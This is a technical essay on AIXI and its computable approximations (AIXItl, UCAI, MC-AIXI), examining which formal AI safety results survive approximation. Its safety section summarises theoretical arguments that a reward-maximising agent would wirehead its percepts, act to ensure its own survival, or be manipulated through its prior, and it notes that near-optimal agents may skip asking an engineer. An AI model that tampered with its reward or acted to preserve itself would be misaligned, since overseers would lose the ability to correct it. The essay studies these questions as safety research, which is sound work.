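# Which safety results about AIXI carry over to its computable approximations

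## What AIXI is and what has been argued from it about safety

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that learns about an unknown environment and acts to collect as much reward as possible. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000. It combines sequential decision theory, which gives the best actions for known probabilities, with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which supplies the probabilities when they are unknown. No computer can run AIXI, because its definition sums over all possible programs, and no algorithm can determine what every program will do.

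Theorists still use AIXI as a model of very capable AI, and several of the best-known formal arguments about AI safety concern AIXI or a close variant. One computable approximation, Hutter's own AIXItl, considers all programs up to a set length and running time and picks the one with the highest provable value estimate. Another, MC-AIXI, by Joel Veness and colleagues, learns with a restricted class of models and plans by random sampling. Whether a safety argument applies to either depends on which parts of AIXI the argument uses.

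### The loop and the planner

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) describes an agent that interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a percept, which is an observation plus a numerical reward. The history is the sequence of actions and percepts so far, and a policy gives an action for every history. Hutter assumes finitely many actions and percepts, and rewards that are bounded and never negative. Unlike much of reinforcement learning, his framework does not assume that situations recur or that mistakes can be undone, so it allows for traps, which are situations from which no later action can recover the lost reward.

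The value of a policy is the total reward the agent expects under it, from a given history on. For the best policy, value obeys a recursion:

$$V^*(h)=\max_{a}\sum_{e}\rho(e\mid ha)\,\bigl[\,r(e)+V^*(hae)\,\bigr]$$

Here h is the history, a is a candidate action, e is a possible percept and r(e) is the reward in it. ρ is the agent's belief, meaning the probabilities it assigns to the next percept after each history and action. The sum averages over possible percepts and the maximum takes the best action. Planning by alternating the two at each future step is called expectimax. The horizon is the number of steps the agent plans ahead, and value beyond it counts as zero.

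The agent's behavior depends a good deal on its horizon. Hutter gives the example of a series of chess games in which the agent is rewarded only at the end of each game it wins. An agent with a horizon of one move plays very bad chess, while one with a horizon much longer than a game tries to win as many games as it can.

If ρ equals the true probabilities, usually written μ, the agent is optimal by construction. AIXI is the agent whose belief ρ is the universal prior.

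### The universal prior and AIXI's formula

Solomonoff's prior probability for a string is the chance that a universal Turing machine, an abstract computer that can run any program, produces output beginning with that string when its program is chosen by coin flips. The chance of getting a particular program of ℓ bits is 2^(−ℓ), so the string's prior probability is the sum of these weights over all programs whose output begins with it. This prior favours strings with short descriptions.

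Hutter extends the idea by letting the programs read the agent's actions as input. Each program q then amounts to a candidate environment, turning a sequence of actions into a sequence of percepts. The universal prior ξ is the mixture of them all. With ξ in the planner, AIXI's action in cycle k is

$$a_k=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

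The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that reproduce the whole history so far and then continue with one particular imagined future. Programs that got even one past percept wrong are excluded, and this exclusion is the only learning AIXI does. The bracket before that sum is the total reward in the imagined future, from now to the final cycle m. The alternating sums and maxima are expectimax again, written out in full.

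Some programs stop producing output after a while, so the probabilities that ξ gives to the possible next percepts can add up to less than 1. Such an assignment is called a semimeasure. Hutter treats the shortfall as a defect that one can accept or correct. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) defines a wider family of agents for which every possible history needs a utility, and this makes the shortfall harder to dismiss.

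Solomonoff proved that ξ's probabilities converge to those of the true distribution μ whenever μ is computable. For binary sequences, the total expected squared error over all time is at most about 0.35 times the length in bits of the shortest program for μ, plus a constant. Hutter notes that this convergence is not enough to make AIXI behave like the agent that knows μ. An agent sees the results only of the actions it takes, and may never learn what the others would have led to.

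### A case with two programs

Suppose an agent has two buttons, and only two programs are consistent with its history. (AIXI's real sum always has infinitely many terms.) Both programs predict a reward of 0.5 every time the agent presses the left button, but their predictions for the right button differ.

| | Length | Weight | Share of belief | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
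| Program B | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

With a horizon of one step, the agent presses left, because left is worth 0.5 and right is worth 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48.

With a horizon of two steps, the agent presses right first instead. Pressing left teaches it nothing, so the best plan that starts with left is to press left twice, for a total reward of 1.00. Pressing right reveals which program is true. If it is A, the agent switches to left and collects 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9. If it is B, the agent stays with right and collects 1.6. The expected total for pressing right first is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 1.04, which is higher. AIXI has no separate instruction to explore, and does so only when it expects the information to add more reward within the horizon than the agent gives up by gathering it.

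The agent's choice in this example also depends on the programs' lengths, which depend on the choice of universal machine. On a machine that needed 5 bits for A and 3 for B, the shares would swap, pressing right would be worth 0.72, and even the short-sighted agent would do it. In Solomonoff's theory of prediction, changing the machine changes the error bounds only by a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that no such theorem is known for AIXI.

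### The safety results and what they rest on

Theorists have drawn six main conclusions about safety from AIXI and its relatives.

- On wireheading, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, argue that a reward-maximising agent able to rewrite its own percepts will feed itself the maximum reward.
- On self-modification, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, prove that an agent makes only harmless changes to itself if it foresees their effects and judges them by its present utility function.
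- On bad priors, Leike and Hutter show that an unlucky or hostile choice of universal machine makes AIXI misbehave drastically, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the upshot: under such a prior AIXI need not converge to optimal behaviour.
- On manipulation, an informal argument holds that some short programs simulate whole worlds, whose inhabitants could bend the prior's predictions to their own ends.
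- On death, Ring and Orseau argue that a wireheading agent whose code the environment can alter may act exactly like an agent whose only aim is to survive.
- On embeddedness, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, note that AIXI considers only computable environments and is itself uncomputable, so it cannot regard itself as part of the world.

These arguments draw on different parts of the formula. Ring and Orseau define their agent with an arbitrary belief ρ and mention AIXI as the special case where ρ is ξ. Their argument that the agent will wirehead compares the value of using the device with the value of leaving it alone, and doesn't use program lengths. Everitt and colleagues also leave ρ open, and mainly assume that it gives every percept nonzero probability and that percepts don't depend on the agent's changes to itself.

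Both arguments need the maximum in the recursion, which means the agent has to find the best action and take it. Everitt and colleagues rule out a harmful self-modification because it has a strictly lower value than leaving the policy unchanged. An exact maximiser never accepts a lower value, however small the difference, but a planner that makes small errors might.

The arguments about bad priors and manipulation depend on ξ itself. Leike and Hutter get their result by choosing the machine that determines program lengths. The manipulation argument relies on ξ weighting programs by length regardless of running time, so that a simulation of a whole universe can get as much weight as a quick calculation. An agent that learns with a modest class of statistical models may avoid both problems, or it may have analogous ones that need separate analysis.

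"Any belief" is also imprecise. Ring and Orseau assume that their agent has already explored and has come to assign a high enough probability to there being a device that can rewrite its percepts. An agent's model class is the set of environments to which it assigns non-zero probability. If no environment in that class includes such a device, the agent does not meet this assumption, however well it plans.

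When a computable agent takes AIXI's place, a safety result can fare in four ways:

- It holds as stated if the new agent satisfies every premise that the proof uses.
- It holds in weakened form if the conclusion survives with an extra condition, an error term or a probability below one.
- It fails if some premise is false of the new agent and nothing else supports the conclusion. What the agent will do is then an open matter.
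- It reverses if the new agent does the opposite of what the result says.

The two-button example illustrates each case. The exact agent, with a horizon of two steps, presses right first. An agent that considers only programs A and B, gives them the same weights and searches exactly will do the same. An agent that estimates the two values from many random samples will press right with high probability. An agent that accepts any plan within 0.05 of the best may press either button, because their values differ by only 0.04. An agent that can look only one step ahead will press left.

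Few published experiments test the safety results on a running approximation of AIXI, so most conclusions about whether a result carries over have to be inferred by comparing the proof's premises with the algorithm's steps. Such an inference is weaker evidence than a theorem about the algorithm or a measurement of its behavior.

### Why study an agent that nobody can build

Ring and Orseau study uncomputable agents because, as they explain in a footnote, only these are guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, and the guarantee is useful for discussing the theoretical limits of computable agents. Everitt and colleagues similarly argue that one may view perfect rationality as "a limit point for increasing intelligence", and working at that limit lets them set aside most details of architecture. This approach is attractive for safety research because more computing power will not fix a fault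 that is present in the ideal agent.

Nate Soares, writing as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts that AIXI is a powerful model of intelligence but denies that building artificial general intelligence (AGI) reduces to building better approximations of it. A physical AIXItl would be part of the world, yet it is designed as if it were outside the world. Soares constructed a small game in which another party hands over a prize only if the agent rewrites its own program in a particular, visible way. AIXItl controls its output but not its program, so it loses however large it is and however long it trains. Such games may be rare in practice, but they show that the agent that performs best when it is separate from the world may not perform best when it is part of it.

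A second difficulty with arguing from the limit is that computable agents can come ever closer to AIXI in expected reward without coming closer in their actions. A tiny error can change which of two actions of nearly equal value an agent chooses. Safety results are mostly about actions, and an almost optimal agent can still take a dangerous action if doing so lowers its expected reward only slightly.

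*From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, gives a fairly clear picture of how researchers rate these ideas in 2026. Hutter and Orseau are among its fourteen authors, so one would expect some sympathy for AIXI. Genewein and colleagues put AIXI at the top of the scale of machine intelligence, as the agent with the highest possible average reward across all computable tasks when simpler tasks count for more. Real systems could only approach it from below. They add that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so it should be compared with a model's architecture and training method together, not with a finished model.

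The report is much less enthusiastic about the approximations. Some algorithms are guaranteed to improve with more computation, but they remain impractical, and the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing resources for linear gains. The report cites the work of Veness and colleagues as a more sophisticated attempt. It also concedes that AIXI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI, and compares the theory to thermodynamics, which does not tell an engineer how to build an engine.

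Genewein and colleagues favour the view that training a large language model to predict text is a resource-limited approximation of universal prediction, and that adding search and planning would follow AIXI's design. They call the arguments for this incomplete and inconclusive. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) makes a related case for AIXI as a model of advanced agents, arguing that AIXI idealises large neural networks' preference for simple explanations.

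AIXI Labs, a safety organisation announced in July 2026, bases its research programme on its founders' belief that agents trained by reinforcement learning over long horizons converge towards some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful. The founders admit that the claim needs more rigour and that they are unsure how close the convergence is.

A commenter on the announcement distinguished two readings of the claim. The commenter found it plausible that theorists can define a sequence of agents that converges to something like AIXI, but saw little reason to believe that the systems companies actually train are converging to it, because developers use rewards as a signal to shape behaviour, mostly over short episodes, and keep methods that do this well. The objection seems right as far as the evidence goes. A member of the lab replied that language models are the best approximation of AIXI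 anyone knows. That may be true, but nobody can yet say which term of the formula a language model replaces, or with what, whereas both are known for AIXItl and MC-AIXI.

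## How close a computation can come to AIXI, and how AIXItl works

AIXI is uncomputable, so a program can only approximate it. AIXItl still uses the universal prior ξ to measure how good a policy is, but gives up the exact search for the best action. Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter have used computability theory to answer most of the question of how close a program can come to AIXI.

### Degrees of uncomputability

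Some uncomputable problems are harder than others, and logicians rank them in the arithmetical hierarchy. Its lowest level, Δ₁, contains the questions that a program can always answer in finite time. Whether a given program ever halts is a harder question. Running the program will eventually confirm that it halts if it does, but waiting can never confirm that it runs forever. The level Σ₁ contains questions like this one, for which a finite search can confirm a yes.

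The level Δ₂ holds the limit-computable questions, for which a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the correct answer, though nothing shows when it has settled. Whether a given program halts is one such question, because another program can run it, guess "no" at first and switch to "yes" if it halts. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), a paper on agents at this level that can reason about one another, describes such approximation as having "arbitrary but unknown precision". Ordinary programs cannot converge on the answers to questions beyond Δ₂. For questions at Δ₃, convergence would require a machine with an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers every halting question.

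Leike and Hutter (2015) argue in *On the Computability of AIXI* that a theoretical ideal must be limit computable to guide practical work. AIXI's beliefs are limit computable. A program can approximate ξ from below by running all environment programs in parallel and adding the weight of each one that reproduces the history. The probability of the next percept is a ratio of two such sums. Each sum only rises, but the ratio can rise or fall, so the estimates converge without a known margin of error. The same holds for the value of an action.

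The difficulty lies in choosing between actions. If two actions differ in value, accurate enough estimates will eventually show which is better. But if their values are exactly equal, the estimates may keep switching which action is ahead, and no stage of the computation reveals the tie. The program may then never settle on an action, even though either would do. An agent that tolerates a small loss ε avoids this problem because it can stop comparing once its estimates are accurate enough.

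Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, give these upper bounds:

| Agent | Exactly optimal policy | ε-optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never stops | Δ₂ | Δ₁ |
| AIXI, counting all rewards | Δ₃ | Δ₂ |
| AIXI, counting only rewards in futures that never end | Δ₄ | Δ₃ |

The last row uses a definition of value from Hutter's 2005 book. In the paper's example, one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment stops, while the other gives a tiny reward and the environment continues forever with no further reward. An agent using the book's definition chooses the tiny reward. The recursion for value given earlier avoids this mistake by counting all rewards, and it also places the agent one level lower. Wyeth and Hutter likewise find that computability depends on how one treats the probability missing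 from ξ. They get slightly better results when they treat it as total ignorance than as a chance of death.

### A correction to an earlier claim

Hutter wrote in 2003 that AIXI's output is "approximable", meaning that some algorithm's successive outputs eventually converge to the right one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that this is another name for limit computable. Leike and Hutter correct the 2003 claim, stating that AIXI is not limit computable, though ε-optimal versions of it are. A program can approximate the value of each action and use those values to obtain a policy nearly as good as AIXI's.

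Leike and Hutter construct one particular environment in which the optimal policy, with a fixed tie-breaking rule, decides problems outside Δ₂. For AIXI itself, counting all rewards, they prove only a Σ₁ lower bound, and only for a specially chosen universal machine. A problem can meet that bound and still be limit computable. Hutter's 2003 claim is therefore no longer justified, but nobody has shown it to be false for every universal machine.

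AIXI is provably not computable, whichever universal machine is used to define it. If it were, some computable environment could contain a copy of AIXI's policy, give a reward of 0 as long as the agent follows that policy, and give a reward of 1 in every cycle after the agent first departs from it. Because this environment is computable, it has some positive weight w in ξ. AIXI follows its own policy, so it receives only zero rewards and comes to expect almost no reward from continuing to follow it. Departing from the policy has an expected value of at least w. At some point AIXI must therefore prefer to depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

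### Nearly the same value, opposite actions

A policy is ε-optimal if, after every history, its value is less than ε below the best possible. A limit-computable version can estimate the value of each action to within ε/2 and take the action with the highest estimate. Leike and Hutter add that ε may shrink towards zero over time at any computable rate, and conclude that settling for ε-optimality is not very restrictive. Their conclusion seems right for the agent's reward but not for its actions.

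An ε-optimal policy can do the opposite of the best policy at every step. Suppose an agent has to deal with ten faults in a machine, one after another, and each time it can ask an engineer first or act at once. Asking gives a reward of 0.900 and acting at once gives 0.899, so the best policy asks every time and gets a total of 9.00. A policy that never asks gets 8.99. After any history its shortfall is at most 0.01, so it is ε-optimal for ε = 0.02.

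A theorem that the exact agent always asks would be true here but would not show whether the approximate agent asks. If the two payments were swapped, the exact agent would never ask and an ε-optimal agent might always ask, so approximation can also make an agent safer. The size of ε limits how much reward the agent loses, but it limits the harm to anyone else only if the reward measures that harm.

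An ε-optimal agent still cannot take an action that lowers the achievable value by δ if ε is no larger than δ. In the example, an agent with ε set to 0.0005 must ask every time. A safety result that depends on a definite gap in value still holds for agents with a small enough ε, but a result that needs only a strict inequality may not. An ε-optimiser that can rewrite itself may also accept a slightly worse successor.

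Leike and Hutter construct a universal machine on which no program can compute even an ε-optimal version of AIXI with ε = 1/9, because any such version has to solve the halting problem. They give half of the prior weight to an environment that at some point shows the agent a number n. One action then gives a reward of 1/2 forever. The other gives a reward of 1 forever if program n halts, and otherwise the environment eventually stops. The two actions differ in value by at least 1/8, which is more than ε, so the agent's choice reveals whether program n halts.

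No program can make that choice correctly for every n. On this machine, AIXItl therefore falls at least 1/9 short of the best value after some histories, on a scale from 0 to 1, whatever its limits on length and time. A safety theorem about ε-optimal agents does not automatically apply to AIXItl. No one can compute the shortfall in general because, as Genewein and colleagues note, the intelligence measure on which AIXI scores highest is uncomputable.

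### The simpler design: bounding the environment models

Before presenting AIXItl, Hutter considers a more obvious way to make AIXI computable. He keeps the expectimax planner and replaces ξ with a mixture of only the environment models that are at most l bits long and run within t steps. This mixture is computable, and it approaches ξ as l and t grow. An agent using it does well if some model within the limits describes the real environment accurately enough. Hutter thinks many problems meet this condition, but names strategic opponents and the chemistry of biomolecules as likely exceptions.

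The planner is expensive. With |A| possible actions, |E| possible percepts and a horizon of h steps, each cycle takes time of the order of

$$|A|^h\,|E|^h\cdot 2^l\cdot t .$$

With 4 actions, 16 percepts and a horizon of 10, the product of the first two factors is 2^60, or about 10^18. Allowing models of up to 20 bits multiplies this by about a million.

Hutter's main complaint is that the agent's guarantee is weak. The agent does as well as any agent that knows its environment and searches every line of play by brute force, but it needs 2^l times the computation. A brute-force chess player with a reasonable amount of time plays very poorly, so matching one achieves little. The agent also doesn't reuse work from earlier cycles. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter calls the approximation obtained from computable versions of ξ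 "crude".

### The AIXItl algorithm

AIXItl searches over policies instead of environment models. Each candidate is a program p that reads the history and outputs two things in each cycle k: an action, and a number w that estimates how much reward p would collect from then on. Hutter calls this number the claimed reward. AIXItl takes the action with the highest claim, so it needs protection against programs that output huge numbers for no reason. The protection is a condition called valid approximation, which Hutter first stated in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*:

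$$w_k^p(h)\;\le\;V_\xi^p(h)\qquad\text{for every cycle }k\text{ and every history }h.$$

The right-hand side is the value of policy p under the full universal prior. A program satisfies the condition if it never overstates its own value, and AIXItl admits only programs that have a short proof of this.

The algorithm has a setup phase, which it runs once, and a loop.

1. It writes out every string of l_P bits and checks whether the string encodes a valid proof, in a fixed logical system, that some program p never overstates its value. It keeps the programs for which it finds a proof.
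2. It discards programs longer than l bits.
3. It puts a timer on each remaining program. If p has not produced its output within t steps in some cycle, the timer stops it, sets its claim to zero and supplies an arbitrary action.
4. In each cycle, it runs all the remaining programs on the history so far. The programs may continue from their earlier work.
5. It takes the action of the program with the highest claim, receives the next percept and repeats from step 4.

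We can prove the required statements about V even though it is uncomputable, because the condition requires only a lower bound. Hutter leaves V unnormalised, so it is a sum over all environment programs consistent with the history, each contributing its weight times the reward p would earn in it. Rewards are never negative, so any part of this sum is a lower bound on V.

For example, suppose a calculation shows that a 3-bit environment program fits the history and would give p a total reward of 4. Then p's value is at least 4/8 = 0.5. If a 5-bit program also fits and would give p a total reward of 8, the bound rises to 0.5 + 8/32 = 0.75. Environments that the calculation has not reached add nothing to the bound.

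A program can also check its estimate in every cycle and output zero when it cannot justify a higher value. It is easy to prove that such a program never overstates its value, because the proof only has to show that the program contains this check.

### What the theorem guarantees, and at what cost

Hutter's optimality theorem covers every program p that is at most l bits long, takes at most t steps per cycle and has a proof of valid approximation no longer than l_P. AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any such p, which by Hutter's definition means that AIXItl's claim is at least as high as p's in every cycle and after every history. AIXItl's own code is short, with length of order log(l · t · l_P). Setup takes time of order l_P² · 2^(l_P), and each cycle takes time of order 2^l · t.

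The following figures ignore constant factors and assume a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second, with t set to a million steps.

| Program length l | Proof length l_P | Setup | Each cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 100 bits | 400 million years | 1 microsecond |
| 100 bits | 1,000 bits | about 10^281 years | 40 billion years |

A hundred bits is about a dozen typed characters. Setup takes most of the computation because a proof about a program has to include the program and is normally much longer. Hutter accepts the factor 2^l as a known drawback of methods that run every candidate, and suggests that genetic algorithms or better theorem provers could replace the blind search. AIXItl is useful for proving results about, but as a working agent it is useful for toy problems at most.

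The theorem compares programs' claims, and a higher claim does not necessarily bring more reward. One reason, which Hutter acknowledges, is that some programs may choose good actions quickly but take far too long to justify them, and others may be valid but have no proof of validity, or only a very long one. AIXItl gives the first kind little influence because their claims are low, and it excludes the second kind.

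### Changing programs in mid-plan

A second reason is that AIXItl chooses which program to follow again in every cycle. Each claim is a lower bound on the reward a program would get if it stayed in control, but AIXItl may switch to a different program in the next cycle. Hutter notes that taking over a chess game from another player is difficult, and he expects switching programs to work best between loosely connected episodes.

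The effect can be severe. Suppose an agent has a field for three cycles and, for simplicity, its beliefs about the field are certain and correct. Digging for roots gives a reward of 1 per cycle and destroys any crop. Sowing in the first cycle and waiting in the second gives no reward, but harvesting in the third then gives 9. Program A sows, waits and harvests, while Program B digs in every cycle.

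| Cycle | A's claim | B's claim | AIXItl's action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 3 | Sow (A) | 0 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | Dig (B) | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | Dig (B) | 1 |

A alone would have earned 9 and B alone 3, but AIXItl earns only 2. No claim is too high. In the second cycle A's plan is still worth 9, but A claims only 1.5, which the condition allows. Hutter's theorem also holds, since AIXItl always has the highest claim available.

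This couldn't happen if each program's claim in a cycle were at most the reward it expects from its next action plus the claim it expects to make in the following cycle. If the final cycle is fixed, one can then show by working backwards from it that AIXItl's actual value is at least its highest claim. A breaks this rule when its claim falls from 8 to 1.5 although it has received no reward. Valid approximation doesn't include the rule, so the guarantee covers each program separately, not the agent that switches between them.

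The timer causes a similar gap. The proof in step 1 is about the program as written, but the timer may later stop that program and substitute an arbitrary action. A claim made in one cycle can then be too high for the timed version, even though the proof is correct.

AIXI takes the action with the highest value, whereas AIXItl compares justified value estimates from short programs. Safety arguments therefore cannot treat AIXItl as an agent with a slightly inaccurate value function. Some conclusions still carry over, because a valid program that recommends action b never gives an estimate above the best value achievable after b. If an eligible program recommends a different action with an estimate above that value, AIXItl will not take b.

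In the second cycle of the example, digging is worth at most 2. If A could have justified claiming a value above 2 for waiting, AIXItl would have waited. An argument about AIXI therefore applies to AIXItl at a given history if the preferred action's advantage is large enough and easy enough to prove that a program within the limits can establish it.

Hutter expects AIXItl to converge to AIXI "in some sense" as l, t and l_P grow, and the same reasoning makes this more precise. He shows that some programs with provably valid claims come as close as one likes to the optimal value. So at any fixed history where AIXI has a single best action, AIXItl takes that action once the limits are large enough. There is no general way to compute how large they must be, and a single setting may not be enough for every history. Where actions tie for best, AIXItl may take any of them.

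### Which part of AIXI the limits apply to

AIXItl limits the length and running time of its candidate policies, but still judges them by their value under the full ξ. Descriptions of AIXItl, such as the one in the survey *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), often say instead that it considers only short and fast models of the environment. That description fits the time-bounded mixture that Hutter considers first and finds inadequate. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that Hutter considers both limits on environment models and limits on policies.

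The difference between the time-bounded mixture and AIXItl's standard matters for safety arguments that depend on the universal prior. An agent using the time-bounded mixture gives no weight to an environment program that needs more than t steps, such as a detailed simulation of a world. AIXItl's standard includes that program at full weight. The program can affect what AIXItl does only if some candidate can establish a reward in it, but Hutter points out that a proof may do this without running the slow program. Arguments about such programs are weaker for AIXItl because rewards in them are hard to establish, not because its definition excludes the programs.

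An agent with limited computing power also lacks some of AIXI's abilities. Hutter's example is decrypting a message encrypted with a public key. AIXI needs very little information to learn to do this, because the decryption procedure has a short description and AIXI has no limit on running time. The procedure is extremely slow because it has to find the prime factors of the key. AIXItl could in theory find them during setup, but no practical amount of setup time would be enough. An argument that AIXI would defeat some safeguard may depend on unlimited computation.

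### Katayama's computable variants

Katayama (2018), in *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, keeps the expectimax planner but writes the environment models in a language whose programs always finish, such as a typed lambda calculus. This removes infinite loops without a time limit, and Katayama doesn't limit program length either.

There are still infinitely many models, but longer ones carry less weight, so the contribution of those not yet examined shrinks towards zero. Katayama proves that a program can compute each action's value to any required precision. This is stronger than limit computability because each digit the program produces is final. AIXI's values lack this property because some environment programs never finish, and there is no general way to tell which ones.

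Ties remain a problem, since comparing two equal numbers digit by digit never ends. Katayama therefore alters the weight of every model by a tiny random amount, for instance one part in 2^64 or less. Exact ties then have probability zero, and he proves in a second theorem that the whole agent, including its choice of action, is computable with probability 1. He calls this agent Unlimited Computable AI, or UCAI. It considers longer models only when the shorter ones are not enough to determine the best action.

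Katayama's claim that UCAI is more powerful than AIXItl depends on treating AIXItl's limits as limits on environment models. His language can express any model that runs within a fixed time limit, so the claim is reasonable when UCAI is compared with Hutter's time-bounded mixture. This does not establish that UCAI outperforms AIXItl itself, because AIXItl evaluates policies using a prior that covers all computable environments, and a language whose programs always finish cannot express all of them. Katayama answers that a realistic environment does not require unlimited computation within a single step of interaction.

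UCAI is nonetheless an interesting case for safety results, because it is computable and still maximises exactly with probability 1. The arguments about wireheading and self-modification require exact maximisation, but whether they apply to UCAI also depends on their other premises, especially on which environments UCAI's language can express.

The theorems do not bound how long a decision takes, and *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* judges that UCAI has the same computation-time problem as AIXItl. Katayama suggests that under a deadline the agent could choose at random among the actions still tied on the digits computed so far. That agent would no longer maximise exactly, and two actions whose values differ only in a later digit can be as different as asking the engineer and not asking.

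## How MC-AIXI learns and plans

AIXItl keeps the universal prior as its standard and is far too slow to run. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) describes MC-AIXI, an agent that gives up that prior and learns small games on an ordinary workstation. MC-AIXI keeps the form of AIXI's equation but replaces the universal prior ξ with context tree weighting, a data compression method that mixes a huge number of simple statistical models. It also replaces exact expectimax with ρUCT, which estimates the value of each action from randomly sampled futures.

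### Learning with a mixture of trees

MC-AIXI encodes every action, observation and reward as a block of bits, so its history is one long binary string. Its models are prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from at most the last D bits. Each path through a tree starts with the most recent bit, works backwards, and ends in a leaf that holds the probability that the next bit is 1. Paths can differ in length, so a tree may use only the last bit when that bit is 1, but the last two when it is 0.

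The leaf probabilities come from counting. A leaf that has seen a zeros and b ones gives the next bit a probability of being 1 equal to

$$\frac{b+\tfrac12}{a+b+1}.$$

This estimate starts at one half and never reaches 0 or 1. The trees use the agent's actions as context for predicting percepts, but don't predict the actions themselves.

The agent doesn't know which tree is right, so it mixes the predictions of all trees of depth up to D. The prior weight of a tree M is 2^(−Γ(M)), where Γ(M) is the number of nodes in the tree, not counting leaves at the maximum depth. Small trees therefore get more weight, as short programs do in AIXI. A tree with a single leaf, which ignores the context, gets a weight of 1/2. A tree with ten leaves, none of them at the maximum depth, has 19 nodes and gets a weight of about one in 500,000.

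With D = 2 there are only five trees, few enough to work out a prediction by hand. Suppose the history is 10010010. It repeats the pattern 100, so the next bit should be 0. The first two bits serve only as context, which leaves six to learn from.

| What the tree looks at | Prior weight | Probability of the six bits | Share of belief | Chance that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 0.007 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
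| The last bit | 1/8 | 0.009 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| The last bit and, if it is 0, the one before | 1/8 | 0.053 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| The last bit and, if it is 1, the one before | 1/8 | 0.009 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| The last two bits | 1/8 | 0.053 | 0.35 | 0.83 |

The average of the trees' predictions, weighted by each tree's share of belief, is 0.76. The tree that ignores context began with half of the belief and has already lost most of it. Two trees predict the pattern well because they distinguish a 0 that follows a 1 from a 0 that follows a 0.

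Listing the trees is hopeless at the depths the agent really uses, because their number grows roughly as 2^(2^D). Context tree weighting avoids the list. It stores one set of counts for each context n and combines them with a recursion:

$$P^{n}=\tfrac12\,P_{\text{count}}^{n}+\tfrac12\,P^{n0}\,P^{n1}$$

Here P_count is the probability that the counting rule gives to all the bits seen after context n, and n0 and n1 are the same context extended one bit further into the past. At each context, half the weight goes to stopping there and half to looking back another bit. At the maximum depth, only the counting term remains. The value for the empty context is exactly the weighted sum over all trees. In the example, it is 77/4096 for the six bits and 117/8192 for the six bits followed by a 0, and dividing the second by the first gives 0.76 again. A new bit affects only the contexts it follows, so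 an update takes time proportional to D.

The agent keeps a separate context tree for each bit of a percept. The probabilities it assigns to all possible percepts add up to 1, so MC-AIXI has no counterpart to the probability missing from ξ.

### Planning by sampling futures

Exact expectimax would be too slow even with this model. One of the test problems is a 4 × 4 grid with four actions, two possible percepts and a horizon of 12 steps, which gives 8^12 (about 69 billion) possible futures. MC-AIXI does well on it by sampling 500 futures for each decision.

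ρUCT builds a tree of possible futures that starts from the current history. Each simulation has four steps:

1. It follows the tree downwards, choosing actions by the rule below and drawing percepts at random from the learned model.
2. When it reaches a history that the tree doesn't yet contain, it adds it.
3. It continues with random actions until it reaches the horizon.
4. It updates the average total reward stored at every point along the path.

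The rule in step 1 picks the action a with the highest value of

$$\frac{\hat V(ha)}{m(\beta-\alpha)}+C\sqrt{\frac{\log T(h)}{T(ha)}}.$$

V̂ is the average reward found so far, m is the number of steps left, and β − α is the range of possible rewards. T is the number of visits and C is a constant. The second term is large for rarely tried actions, so the search never stops trying them, even as it concentrates on more promising ones. When time runs out, the planner recommends the action with the highest average reward.

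During each simulation, the agent also updates its learned model on the imagined percepts and undoes the updates afterwards. Planning can therefore account for the value of gaining information.

As the number of simulations grows without limit, the estimates converge to the exact expectimax values for the learned model, and the chance of picking a worse action goes to zero. With a fixed number, the planner can miss rare events. If an action leads to disaster one time in a thousand, there is a 61 per cent chance that the disaster never occurs in 500 simulations of that action. The estimates also average in simulations where the search made poor choices later, which can make a plan that needs several exact steps look worse than it is.

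### The two guarantees

Both guarantees concern environments that are stationary and n-Markov. In such an environment the next percept depends only on the current action and the last n cycles, and in the same way at all times. Suppose a set of trees within the depth limit describes the environment exactly, the agent lives for b cycles, and it never plans more than H steps ahead. Veness and colleagues prove that for every policy π

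$$\sum_{t=1}^{b}\mathbb{E}\bigl[(V_\Upsilon^{\pi}-V_\mu^{\pi})^2\bigr]\le 2H^3r_{\max}^2\Bigl[\sum_j\Gamma(M_j)+\sum_j L_j\,\gamma\bigl(b/L_j\bigr)\Bigr].$$

Υ is the learned mixture and μ is the true environment. M_j is the true tree for percept bit j, L_j is the number of leaves in that tree, and γ(z) = ½ log z + 1 for z ≥ 1. The right-hand side grows only like log b, so the average squared error over a lifetime is of order (log b)/b.

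Suppose the true tree has ten leaves, the percept is a single reward bit, and the horizon is ten cycles, so values lie between 0 and 10. The bound then allows a typical error of about 4 over 10,000 cycles and about 0.5 over a million cycles.

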